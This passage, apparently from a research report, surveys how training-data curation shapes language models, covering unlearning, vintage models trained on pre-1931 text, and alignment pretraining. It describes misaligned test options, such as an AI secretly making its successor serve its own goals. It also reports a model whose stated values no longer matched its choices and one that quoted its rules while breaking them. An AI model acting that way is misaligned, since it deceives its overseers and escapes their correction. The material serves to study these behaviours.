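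Political attitudes combine knowledge and tendencies. Uncensored news lowered the Beijing students' trust in the central government, so some attitudes depend on facts that a filter could remove. If a curator deleted every account of officials taking bribes, a model might describe officials favourably only because its training data contained nothing against them. Its general tendency to praise or criticise could be unchanged. One document about a bribe might then change its answer about that official, but would probably not change the answer of a model with a stronger tendency to defend officials.

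### What the remaining documents imply

A removed fact can often be inferred from facts that remain. Wang, Niu and colleagues studied this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), using *Harry Potter* and unlearning, a technique that adjusts a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen fact. After unlearning, a model may no longer produce the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are brother and sister, but that fact still follows if the model retains the information that Arthur and Molly Weasley are the parents of both.

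To hide the fact properly, a curator has to break every chain of reasoning that leads to it. One chain runs through Arthur and another through Molly, so the curator has to remove at least one more fact from each. Wang and colleagues wrote software that finds these chains and picks the facts whose removal breaks them all with the least damage to the model's other knowledge.

Some chains of inference give only a probable answer. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model no longer knows that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey, but it still knows that the township borders Bernardsville, which is in that county. To hide even a small fact, a developer may therefore have to remove some related facts too, which makes the removal less precise.

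Traces matter only if the model can combine them. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but the steps appear nowhere in the text it is reading or writing. For example, if a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born and immediately names Camilo José Cela, it has presumably combined her birth year, 1989, with that year's winner.

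### The unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could infer a fact that no document in its training data states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which already knew ordinary geography, on thousands of statements about an invented label, "City 50337". The statements gave only the city's distance and direction from well-known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away.

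According to one of the statements, City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. The places at that distance form a ring that passes near the southern tip of Greenland, through western Europe and across West Africa. Suppose that another statement puts the city 5,800 kilometres from New York. The ring around New York crosses the first one only at Paris and at a spot in the open Atlantic west of Liberia. Only Paris is a city, so the two statements together identify it, although neither would alone.

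The researchers did this for five cities, with about 5,000 statements for each, and repeated the training ten times. When asked directly which city a label stood for, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time. It gave the right local food an average probability of 57 percent when the other options came from neighbouring countries. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. In another task, models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write out its formula, such as x + 14.

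Training adjusted the model's parameters to predict thousands of distances, and treating the label as another name for Paris would have made them all easier to predict. The model probably identified the city this way rather than by doing geometry as a person would. If so, a model can infer a hidden fact as a side effect of ordinary training.

But the researchers had hidden only what the label meant. The model's earlier training had already covered where Paris is and what people eat there. The task would be much harder for a model trained without any mention of Paris, because it would have no such city to connect the distances to. The fine-tuning data also consisted entirely of clues, while in a real corpus they are scattered among billions of irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, and thought models of the time were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge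 this way.

### Combining separate facts

Other experiments from the same period found very little ability of this kind. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) taught models the birth years of invented people, along with statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the second person's birth year, their main model was right 5 percent of the time, the same as guessing among 20 possible years. Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text raised this only to 6 percent. When both facts were in the prompt, the model was right every time.

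*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) helps explain why the Paris experiment worked and this one did not. In its experiments, GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, failed to combine two invented facts from fine-tuning. Models could succeed when one of the facts was real and had been learned in pretraining. GPT-3.5 had learned about Paris that way, but not about City 50337.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) also had mixed results in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showed it sample answers and asked which chatbot had written them. GPT-4o could identify the chatbot that always answers in German, but it struggled to identify the one that answers yes-or-no questions wrongly and the one that prefers words beginning with vowels.

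Newer models are much better at combining facts they learned in pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, from around the start of 2026, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

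| Model | Correct when combining two facts | Correct when combining three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance. Progress was also uneven, with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 doing worse than Opus 4. The Gemini scores are the least certain. Users cannot switch off that model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to work around it, and saw a small possibility that some hidden reasoning had raised the scores.

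These tests also make the task harder than it usually is in practice, because many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Once a model has written down the relevant facts, combining them is easy, as the perfect scores on Hu and colleagues' prompts suggest. A curator therefore cannot assume that a model that does poorly when it has to answer at once will also do poorly when it can reason first. But the model would still have to recall the right clues, and someone would have to ask a question that made them relevant.

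O'Brien and colleagues provide more realistic evidence, because they removed a whole subject and left most of general science in place. Their models could have inferred some of the missing facts from what remained, but they still scored at chance on the harder test. One likely reason is that the keyword filter also removed many related documents, which would have left the models without many of the facts they needed for those inferences. But these were fairly small base models, and the test did not let them reason in writing. A stronger test would be to ask a large reasoning model to reconstruct a subject filtered out of its training data.

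Some subjects would be easier to reconstruct than others. A model cannot deduce the result of an experiment that nobody describes, but it might infer emigration from a census that falls by a million people in five years, even if no document mentions anyone leaving.

The model's explanation could be wrong, though. *Generalization or Hallucination?* reports experiments on five language models, which suggest that correct inferences and invented facts come from the same mechanism. The model learns to link ideas whether or not one causes the other. A model that had never read about the famine might infer that it had happened, or it might report an epidemic that never took place.

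## Models trained only on old books and newspapers

Deleting a subject from training data is hard partly because the remaining documents still contain clues about it. A cutoff date avoids most of that problem, since a newspaper printed in 1900 cannot refer to an event of 1950. Several groups have trained models from scratch on text published before a chosen date. Owain Evans named these "vintage" models, and they are the closest thing so far to a model trained only on a closed canon.

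### talkie and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because American copyright had expired on works published up to the end of 1930.

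The team also trained a model of the same design, with the same amount of computing, on modern web pages. The two models scored similarly on tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

The remaining gap is hard to attribute to the cutoff alone, because the twins' corpora differ in much more than their dates. Software had to transcribe every page of talkie's corpus from a scan, and it turned part of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* into near gibberish. In a controlled test with equal computing, a model trained on old texts transcribed this way performed only 30 percent as well as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to 70 percent. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different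 mix of subjects account for much of the remaining gap.

Modern tests also use modern prose. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) selected questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, from a common-sense test. They had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrite some of these in an older style, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. The score of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66 to 54 percent, while talkie's rose from 51 to 52, which cut the modern model's lead from 15 points to 2.

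A closed corpus can produce a fairly capable model, but only if it is enormous. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), a study of small models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, uses a common rule of thumb that a model needs about 20 tokens for each parameter. By this rule, a million words, somewhat more than the King James Bible, would support a model of only about a hundred thousand parameters. The model talkie fits the rule exactly, with 260 billion tokens for 13 billion parameters. The rule describes the efficient use of computing and isn't a strict limit, since developers can train on a corpus more than once. Still, no church or ministry ever had a canon nearly large enough to train a useful language model. Training one takes billions of words, far more than any staff could read and check.

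Levine and colleagues planned to release a much larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, in the summer of 2026. They estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text. The larger model does not seem to have appeared. In September, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, still counted the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of its kind. More text and computing would probably help. Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, compared models trained only on text available up to a given year with unrestricted models, and found that the gap narrows substantially with scale.

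### How later facts got in

The cutoff mostly held. Levine and colleagues measured the probability that talkie gave to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The model gave events after 1930 lower probabilities than earlier ones, and the change was sharpest for the 1950s and 1960s. Kocur found a similar effect in Polish. In the largest Polish model, words that came into use after 1918 took about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode than words of the period. That makes a newer six-letter word roughly 400,000 times less likely than a period word of the same length.

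Levine and colleagues built a classifier to find documents with anachronistic wording and removed those documents before training, but later facts still got through. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed laws from his New Deal. The report's text attributes this answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version, while the caption beside it names the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model also had some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

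The answer about Roosevelt dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935 instead of 1933. That mistake would fit a model trained on only a few mentions of the subject, although models of this size often get dates wrong.

Later text can get into the training data because a library has recorded the wrong date or a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old book. It can also get in during transcription, since Levine and colleagues found that the newest AI systems sometimes insert modern facts into the scanned pages they transcribe. Older software reads those pages less accurately, so the team had to choose between more transcription errors and the risk of added modern facts.

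Luo and colleagues traced individual leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. Asked when Czechoslovakia was founded, the model correctly answered 1918. The likely source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, though a censor searching for news of the new republic would probably not start there. The series began in 1882, and a library catalogue may give only the year of a series' first volume, so volumes from after 1913 passed the date filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

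Checking the text also has limits. Kocur searched the Polish corpus for words such as "gestapo" and for dates after 1918, but many of the apparent leaks were false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, an encyclopaedia's "1989" was a misreading of 1289, and a loan made in 1908 ran until 1968.

Other documents did not belong in the corpus but contained no suspicious words. Thirteen were scans from lending collections that hold modern editions, and none had been flagged by catalogue date. One online library files books by the author's period, so eleven volumes of Proust in a Polish translation of the late 1930s also got in. Kocur estimates that this library's later texts still make up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the 3.1 billion words in the corpus, or roughly 1.2 to 12 million words.

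The filtered biology models, by contrast, stayed at chance on the harder test, probably because far fewer documents discuss specialised science than mention a president or a new country.

### TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B

Two other projects tried to exclude later text more strictly, or to set cutoffs at several dates. TypewriterLM's corpus covers 1700 to 1913, and nearly 98 percent of it comes from books in Harvard's library. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits, which libraries or publishers may have added later. They also built the model's token vocabulary from the old text so that it would contain no pieces of modern words.

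Ranke-4B is a family of models from a University of Zurich team that includes Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote the study of Nazi schooling. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can make a modern model forget what happened after 1913, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot unlearn the war that followed. They therefore pretrained and fine-tuned each model only on text from before its cutoff date. A summary on the developer site daily.dev lists the five cutoffs.

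| | talkie | TypewriterLM | Ranke-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion | 4 billion |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens, used about 2.6 times | 80 billion tokens |
| Cutoff | End of 1930 | 1913 | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| Events before the cutoff recalled (strict / lenient) | 34.5% / 53.3% | 6.2% / 20.3% | Not tested |
| Events after the cutoff recalled (strict / lenient) | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.6% | Not tested |

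The last two rows come from a test by Luo and colleagues, who asked each model about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. An answer passed the lenient standard if it gave a correct detail that was not in the question, and the strict standard if it also gave the right year. The figures are for versions the developers had trained to answer questions.

Under the lenient standard, talkie recalled about 9 of 1,025 later events and TypewriterLM about 7 of 1,168. The test can show that later text got in, but a low score doesn't show how much, because the models also missed many of the events their corpora should have covered. Under the same standard, talkie failed on nearly half of those earlier events and TypewriterLM on about four-fifths. A model that can give the year and a detail for only 6 percent of earlier events is unlikely to recall a later one from a stray mention in a report on minerals.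 Luo and colleagues expect leaks to become a bigger problem as these models grow. The results for talkie are consistent with that, since the 13-billion-parameter version had learned more about the years after 1930 than the earlier version, though the team may also have changed the corpus between versions.

Göttlich and colleagues say that models like theirs reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of a period more reliably than modern models prompted to imitate it, but they give no measurements. Their models have five different training cutoffs, so someone could ask the 1929 and 1939 versions the same questions about Germany and attribute most of any difference to the ten years of text between them.

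### A modern judge for an old model

Turning a base model into something people can talk to requires example answers and ratings, and the people who could have supplied them in 1930 are no longer available. Levine and colleagues began with old books that have a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, and turned them into instructions and answers. They then used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate talkie's answers to a range of prompts, and trained talkie towards the higher-rated ones. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and another current model, Claude Opus 4.6.

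The earlier 7-billion-parameter version came out of this process writing in listicles, the numbered lists common on the modern web. A judge can cause this without adding a single document to the corpus, simply by preferring some answers to others. The method the team used, direct preference optimisation, can also turn a mild preference into a strong habit. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one kind of answer by

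(a / b)^(1/β)

where a and b are the shares of comparisons that this kind of answer wins and loses against another, and β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from where it started. Suppose the judge prefers lists 60 percent of the time and β is 0.1, a common value. The odds rise by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that wrote lists in 5 percent of its answers would then write them in about 75 percent. Real training stops short of this ideal, and these numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest how a taste for lists could take over.

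Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of leak. They allowed an answer to contain only words found in the old passage it came from, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this", and a program rejected any answer that broke the rule. They then trained a version of TypewriterLM to write questions for the answers. This gave them nearly 288,000 question-and-answer pairs without a modern model writing the answers or most of the questions.

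The strict rule may have weakened the chat versions. Luo and colleagues compared their two versions with GPT-1900, another vintage model that has less than half as many parameters but learned from answers that modern models had written freely. Their versions won 46.5 and 42 percent of the comparisons. The rule also didn't keep out all modern influence. Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, and a language model chose which answers were good enough to keep, a step that can bring modern preferences into the data even when every word of it is old.

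This matters for the premise that a model has almost no source besides what its curator chose. The developers of talkie chose the judge, but another company had determined how it rated answers. Anyone who restricts a model's training corpus but uses someone else's model as a judge shares control with the people who trained the judge.

### Python in 1930

talkie's corpus ends before the first electronic digital computers. Levine and colleagues wanted to know whether a model without any knowledge of such machines could nonetheless write programs in Python, a modern programming language. They gave vintage models of several sizes a standard set of small programming problems, with a few solved problems in the prompt as examples. A model had 100 attempts at each problem, and one correct attempt was enough.

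The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, but they solved some problems and improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by copying it and changing a plus sign to a minus.

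Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the scoring was generous. If a model has only a 1 percent chance of getting a problem right on any attempt, its chance of getting it right at least once in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. A model that often copied the example with small random changes could sometimes hit on the minus sign. Since documents from after 1930 had reached the corpus, some computer code could have come with them, although the weak results suggest that there was not much.

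Even on the least flattering reading, examples in the prompt allowed talkie to use a notation that did not exist in 1930. The filtered biology models did something similar when researchers gave them the summary of a paper. A model trained on a closed corpus can still use new material in a prompt, at least in small amounts, but someone other than the curator has to be able to write that prompt.

### Whose opinions the models give

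There is much less evidence about the moral and political views in these models' output than about the facts in it. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements, but does not report how often they do so. Luo and colleagues note that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked into TypewriterLM, which would be hard to detect.

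The only controlled experiment measured people's reactions to a model's moral judgements, so it studied the model itself indirectly. Yakura and colleagues asked 240 people to predict whether a model would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither, and what reason it would give. They randomly assigned each participant to talkie or GPT-5.5. People tend to believe that past generations were more moral than the present one, and this belief weakened more among those who had talked with talkie. Presumably they found its judgements worse than they had expected of the past.

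GPT-5.5 and talkie differ in size and training as well as in the date of their text, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the old corpus. Claude's ratings had also helped shape the version of talkie that participants talked to. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed.

A vintage model does not represent a single year either. TypewriterLM's corpus spans more than two centuries, and the model's definitions of words come from different parts of that period. When Luo and colleagues asked it to define "train", it described carriages behind a locomotive. It defined "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and its definition of "matches" left out the kind that people strike.

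These models may not preserve the disagreements of their period. A base model learns something of every side, but a chat model usually gives only one view. If 60 percent of the relevant texts in a corpus oppose votes for women, a model that always gives the most likely answer will oppose them every time. SourceForge's *History LLMs* describes the Ranke models as "aggregate witnesses", but an aggregate of opposing views may match neither side.

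Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report testing whether the disagreement among writers in the training data survives pretraining. Researchers could test this fairly easily by having a base model continue two letters, one that opens in the voice of a bishop and one in the voice of a trade unionist, and comparing the results with real letters by such people. If the continuations differ about as much as the real letters do, the disagreement has survived pretraining. Repeating the test on the chat version would show whether post-training removes it.

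Some opinions never reached the corpus. At a workshop that Göttlich and colleagues organised, a speaker named Ahmad argued that models of this kind depend on which documents survived, which were digitised, and which languages dominated. The reasons for an omission can be trivial. For example, Kocur's corpus lacks the digital library with the best Polish newspapers of the period because the library's server blocked access to the text during collection.

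### Closed by date or closed by doctrine

A cutoff date excludes texts because of when they appeared, regardless of what they argue. talkie's corpus can include socialists and their critics, believers and atheists, and anyone else published in English by 1930. A corpus of Italian books ending in 1583, shortly before Menocchio's first trial, could include the index that restricted his reading as well as the uncut *Decameron* and the Koran in translation, both of which the Inquisition would have removed.

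The writers also worked independently of one another. None of them knew what would happen after 1930, but no single office decided what they should all say or leave out. The developers of talkie controlled almost everything that went into pretraining but chose very few of the opinions in it. Because its sources are independent, a corpus with a cutoff date is more like a large old library than a catechism.

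Filtering a corpus by doctrine should be harder than filtering it by date. The word "gestapo" in a book catalogued under 1890 is almost certainly a sign of an error, but a remark that casts doubt on an official harvest figure contains no such telltale word. Skilled, strongly motivated teams did not manage to keep out all later facts, so a government that tried to remove a political idea from a corpus of the same size would probably miss more.

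A few pages about the New Deal can spoil an experiment that tests whether a model can predict the 1930s. A curator who wants to promote a doctrine might not need a filter that catches everything, because they can tolerate dissenting pages as long as those stay rare. They can also commission new text to outnumber the dissenting pages. Researchers can't add new text to the newspapers of 1913 without giving up the reason for using them.

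## Whether values learned from a corpus survive later training

A curator can also commission text to promote a value. The clearest test of this concerns text about AI, since the web is full of stories and essays in which an AI deceives people or seizes power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to choose that behaviour when a prompt tells it that it is an AI, and whether text about well-behaved AIs has the opposite effect.

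### Four models with different text about AI

The team compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a keyword list to remove documents about AI. The list flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining corpus. The other two used the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, about 1 percent of the total. One model's synthetic text showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

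The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned (what the developers would want) and one misaligned. In one question, the model has to design its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the added text included thousands of documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect carries over to new situations.

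The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | After post-training, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

A model that guesses between two options scores about 50 percent. So does a model that always picks the first option, because Tice and colleagues asked each question in both orders. The unfiltered base model had the strongest tendency to choose by position. If it did so on half the questions, its average of 45 percent would mean it chose the misaligned action on 40 percent of the rest. The scores of 45 and 51 percent therefore show little leaning either way, but the score of 9 percent shows a strong leaning away from the misaligned action.

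These are also small models answering multiple-choice questions. The test measures what a model predicts an AI would do, and a more capable model with real tools might act differently.

### Why adding text worked better than removing it

Removing text about AI left the second model with few examples of any AI facing a serious decision. The added documents about good behaviour often described an AI that considers the harmful action, rejects it and gives its reasons. Tice and colleagues think this is why adding text worked better than removing it. The keyword filter also deleted neutral and favourable text, including a report on a public discussion of military ethics. Combining the filter with the good examples lowered the misaligned share to 4 percent, only 5 points below the share with the good examples alone. This fits the earlier suggestion that filters remove knowledge more reliably than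 propensities.

The team also tried favourable fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it helped much less than the targeted documents. This may be because much of a story is plot and scenery. The targeted documents also resembled the test questions, which may explain part of their advantage. A curator who wants this effect may have to know in advance which situations matter and write about those.

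Timing mattered more than quantity. Adding good examples only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the base model's training, reduced the misaligned share to 6 percent. That was slightly better than adding ten times as much text throughout. The difference was much clearer for bad examples, which raised the share to 67 percent when added only in midtraining and to 51 percent when added throughout.

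### What remained after post-training

All the models were then post-trained in the same way, first on more than 2 million example conversations and then on preference ratings. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one with good examples shrank from 36 percentage points to 22, so about three-fifths of the effect survived. Tice and colleagues then trained the models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, and the rates barely changed.

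The effect of the midtraining examples was less durable. The model that received good examples only in that stage rose from 6 percent to 24 percent after post-training. But a model that received them in a short extra stage at the end, about 1 percent of its training, finished at 15 percent, nearly as low as the 13 percent from adding them throughout. It is hard to see a pattern in these results, and some of the differences could be chance because the team trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000.

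Surprisingly, the model given bad examples throughout ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 27 percent against 35. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it, as other researchers had proposed for toxic text. But models that received the bad examples only late in training finished at about 45 percent, worse than the unfiltered model, so the explanation works only if early exposure helps in a way that late exposure does not. The team also could not explain why the model given bad examples throughout began to improve during midtraining, while it was still receiving them, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

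Post-training might also have done more if its safety examples had covered deception and power-seeking by the AI, which were the subject of the test. Most of them concerned users asking for dangerous or abusive material. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which had none of the added documents, scored 15 percent on the test. It differs from these models in many other ways, but its score suggests that a developer can reach a similar result without those documents.

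### Compassion for animals

Ordinary post-training includes little about animals, so concern for animals is a simple test of whether a value survives training on other subjects. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 synthetic documents, many written as institutional reports, that associated AI assistants with concern for animals. They trained a second model on questions and compassionate answers instead. Another model then graded both models' responses to 26 practical problems, in areas such as farming and wildlife management, on whether the responses took the animals' interests into account.

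The model trained on documents scored 77 percent, and the one trained on answers scored 40 percent. After further training on 5,000 ordinary example answers on other subjects, both scored about 52 percent. The first model had largely lost the value it learned from documents, but the second had improved, possibly because the ordinary examples had a different format from its earlier ones. The initial scores were also an uneven comparison, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

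The type of later training seems to matter a lot. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, gave a model 3,000 compassion documents in midtraining, then trained copies of it on either general helpfulness or computer programming. They used a later version of the same test, with 30 questions in English.

| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5,000 helpful example answers | 36% |
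| 5,000 programming example answers | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,500 helpfulness prompts | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,500 programming prompts | 30% |

One question came from a farmer who wanted to control wild horses. The model trained on helpful answers recommended shooting and fencing, with a budget. The model trained on programming also listed shooting first, but it mentioned the ethical problem and suggested fertility control and adoption.

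Seawell and colleagues think that general advice and moral reasoning overlap inside the model, so training on advice overwrites moral reasoning, while training on programming mostly does not. They also note that the guidelines for people who rate answers leave animals out, and that users rarely ask for concern for animals. A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness examples were poor. They came from a collection with known errors, and the model trained on them also got worse at control questions, which check that a model does not extend concern to things that cannot feel. The experiment also had no third subject, such as mathematics, so it cannot show whether programming is unusually safe or helpfulness unusually damaging.

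Reinforcement learning eroded the value more than training on example answers did, though it used less than a third as many examples. In the earlier study, by contrast, training on example answers greatly reduced compassion and reinforcement learning did not. Both studies scored helpfulness with a reward model from the open project OpenAssistant, but they used different prompts and settings, and nobody has worked out which difference mattered.

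The animal studies also seem to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that most of the effect survived. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added their documents after post-training. But Seawell and colleagues started from a base model, and their model still lost much of the value. Quantity may be a better explanation, since Tice and colleagues added about a thousand times as much text as Brazilek and Tidmarsh.

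### A few contrary examples

Quantity doesn't explain everything, though. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used 190 million tokens of midtraining to teach a model about an invented trading world. There, a dispatcher chooses one of five ships for each voyage and follows a charter of seven rules, even when another ship would be cheaper.

The team then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest ship. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The team repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. These replacements totalled fewer than 100,000 tokens, but the model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

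The result is less lopsided than it sounds. The other 98 percent of the decisions fit both motives equally well, so they did not train the model towards either one. Every decision that distinguished between them favoured profit. The 164 examples were also in exactly the same format as the test, while the 190 million tokens were mostly documents about the charter. Still, a curator might have expected that much text to have more effect.

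The model's answers in conversation hardly changed. It could still recite the charter, and it still gave answers that favoured following the rules over making a profit. Some students in the Chinese textbook study may likewise only have repeated memorised phrases. Here Baines and colleagues could compare the model's answers with its choices, and the two no longer matched, so an inspector who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

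The midtraining also worked poorly for rules that the later examples did not illustrate. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the model on decisions that followed five of the charter's seven rules and tested it on the other two. It followed those two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model never trained on text about the charter. The charter had much less effect when the team trained a different model with reinforcement learning instead of example answers. That model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose the profitable ship.

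A learner that simply kept count would be much harder to turn. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that records how often its surroundings have rewarded following a rule and how often they have rewarded finishing a task at the rule's expense. In simplified form, if these counts are c and t, the agent breaks the rule with probability

t / (c + t)

Suppose that c is 900 and t is 100, so the agent breaks the rule 10 percent of the time. Another 800 rewards for the task alone would raise this to 50 percent. An agent with twice as much early experience in the same proportions would need 1,600. But the first agent would already break the rule 18 percent of the time after 100 of these rewards. Forgetting makes the agent much easier to change. If it remembers only its last 200 experiences, it reaches 50 percent after about 89 rewards for the task.

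Brennan and colleagues tested the idea on small neural networks, not language models. The trading experiment suggests that language models, unlike the simplest version of this agent, don't weigh all their training equally. Recent examples in the right format seem to influence them far more than earlier documents do.

### Which kinds of post-training undo a preference

Developers use several kinds of post-training, which differ in how well they reverse an existing preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared them using survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples giving one group's answers ranged from none to all. Because the study used only post-training, it shows how well one later stage can undo another,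 not how well any of them can undo what a model learned from a corpus.

Models exaggerated the majority view in their training data. If a training set leaned towards one party, the model's answers leaned further towards it. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered removed most of the exaggeration, but its answers still followed the mix of views in the training set. This adds to the concern that a chat model can fail to reflect the disagreement in its training data.

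A second round of training on example answers reliably reset a model's preference. A roughly balanced set brought the model back to the middle, whatever it had learned before. Training on preference ratings had much less effect. A balanced set left the model close to where it had started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. Under reinforcement learning, some models did not become neutral with any mixture tested.

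Their reinforcement learning method compares several of the model's answers to the same question and favours those with above-average scores. If a model always gives the Republican answer, every attempt gets the same score and training doesn't change it. This may also help explain why reinforcement learning changed compassion for animals so much in Seawell and colleagues' experiment. Their model wrote free-form advice, which varies between attempts, so some answers usually scored higher than others.

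An early preference can also make a model's answers harder to change with instructions, even after those answers have become balanced. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore their earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Models that had been neutral from the start switched their answers on 58 percent of the questions, while models that had first learned one party's answers and only later become neutral switched on 5 to 7 percent.

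### When narrow training spreads

Later training can also change a model in ways nobody intended. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds. The model began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century, whereas a pupil who memorised Victorian bird names would still know what year it is.

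In another experiment, researchers trained a model to match numbers with cities, some of them listed under old German names such as Danzig. The training data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and the history of the Empire and the Nazi era. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports the same effect in an open model with 14 billion parameters.

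One theory is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many types of writer, and that fine-tuning selects among them. Suppose, for illustration, that a nineteenth-century writer would use a given archaic bird name half the time, and a modern writer 1 percent of the time. Each such name in the fine-tuning data multiplies the odds of the older writer by 50, so four names would raise odds of one in a million to about 6 to 1. Fine-tuning on a short list of bird names could therefore affect the model's answers about politics or technology. If the theory is right, the effect on other topics depends on the original corpus, because that is where the model learned which words go with which opinions.

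It is hard to predict from the theory what will spread. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. Each copy learned from about 100 examples. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

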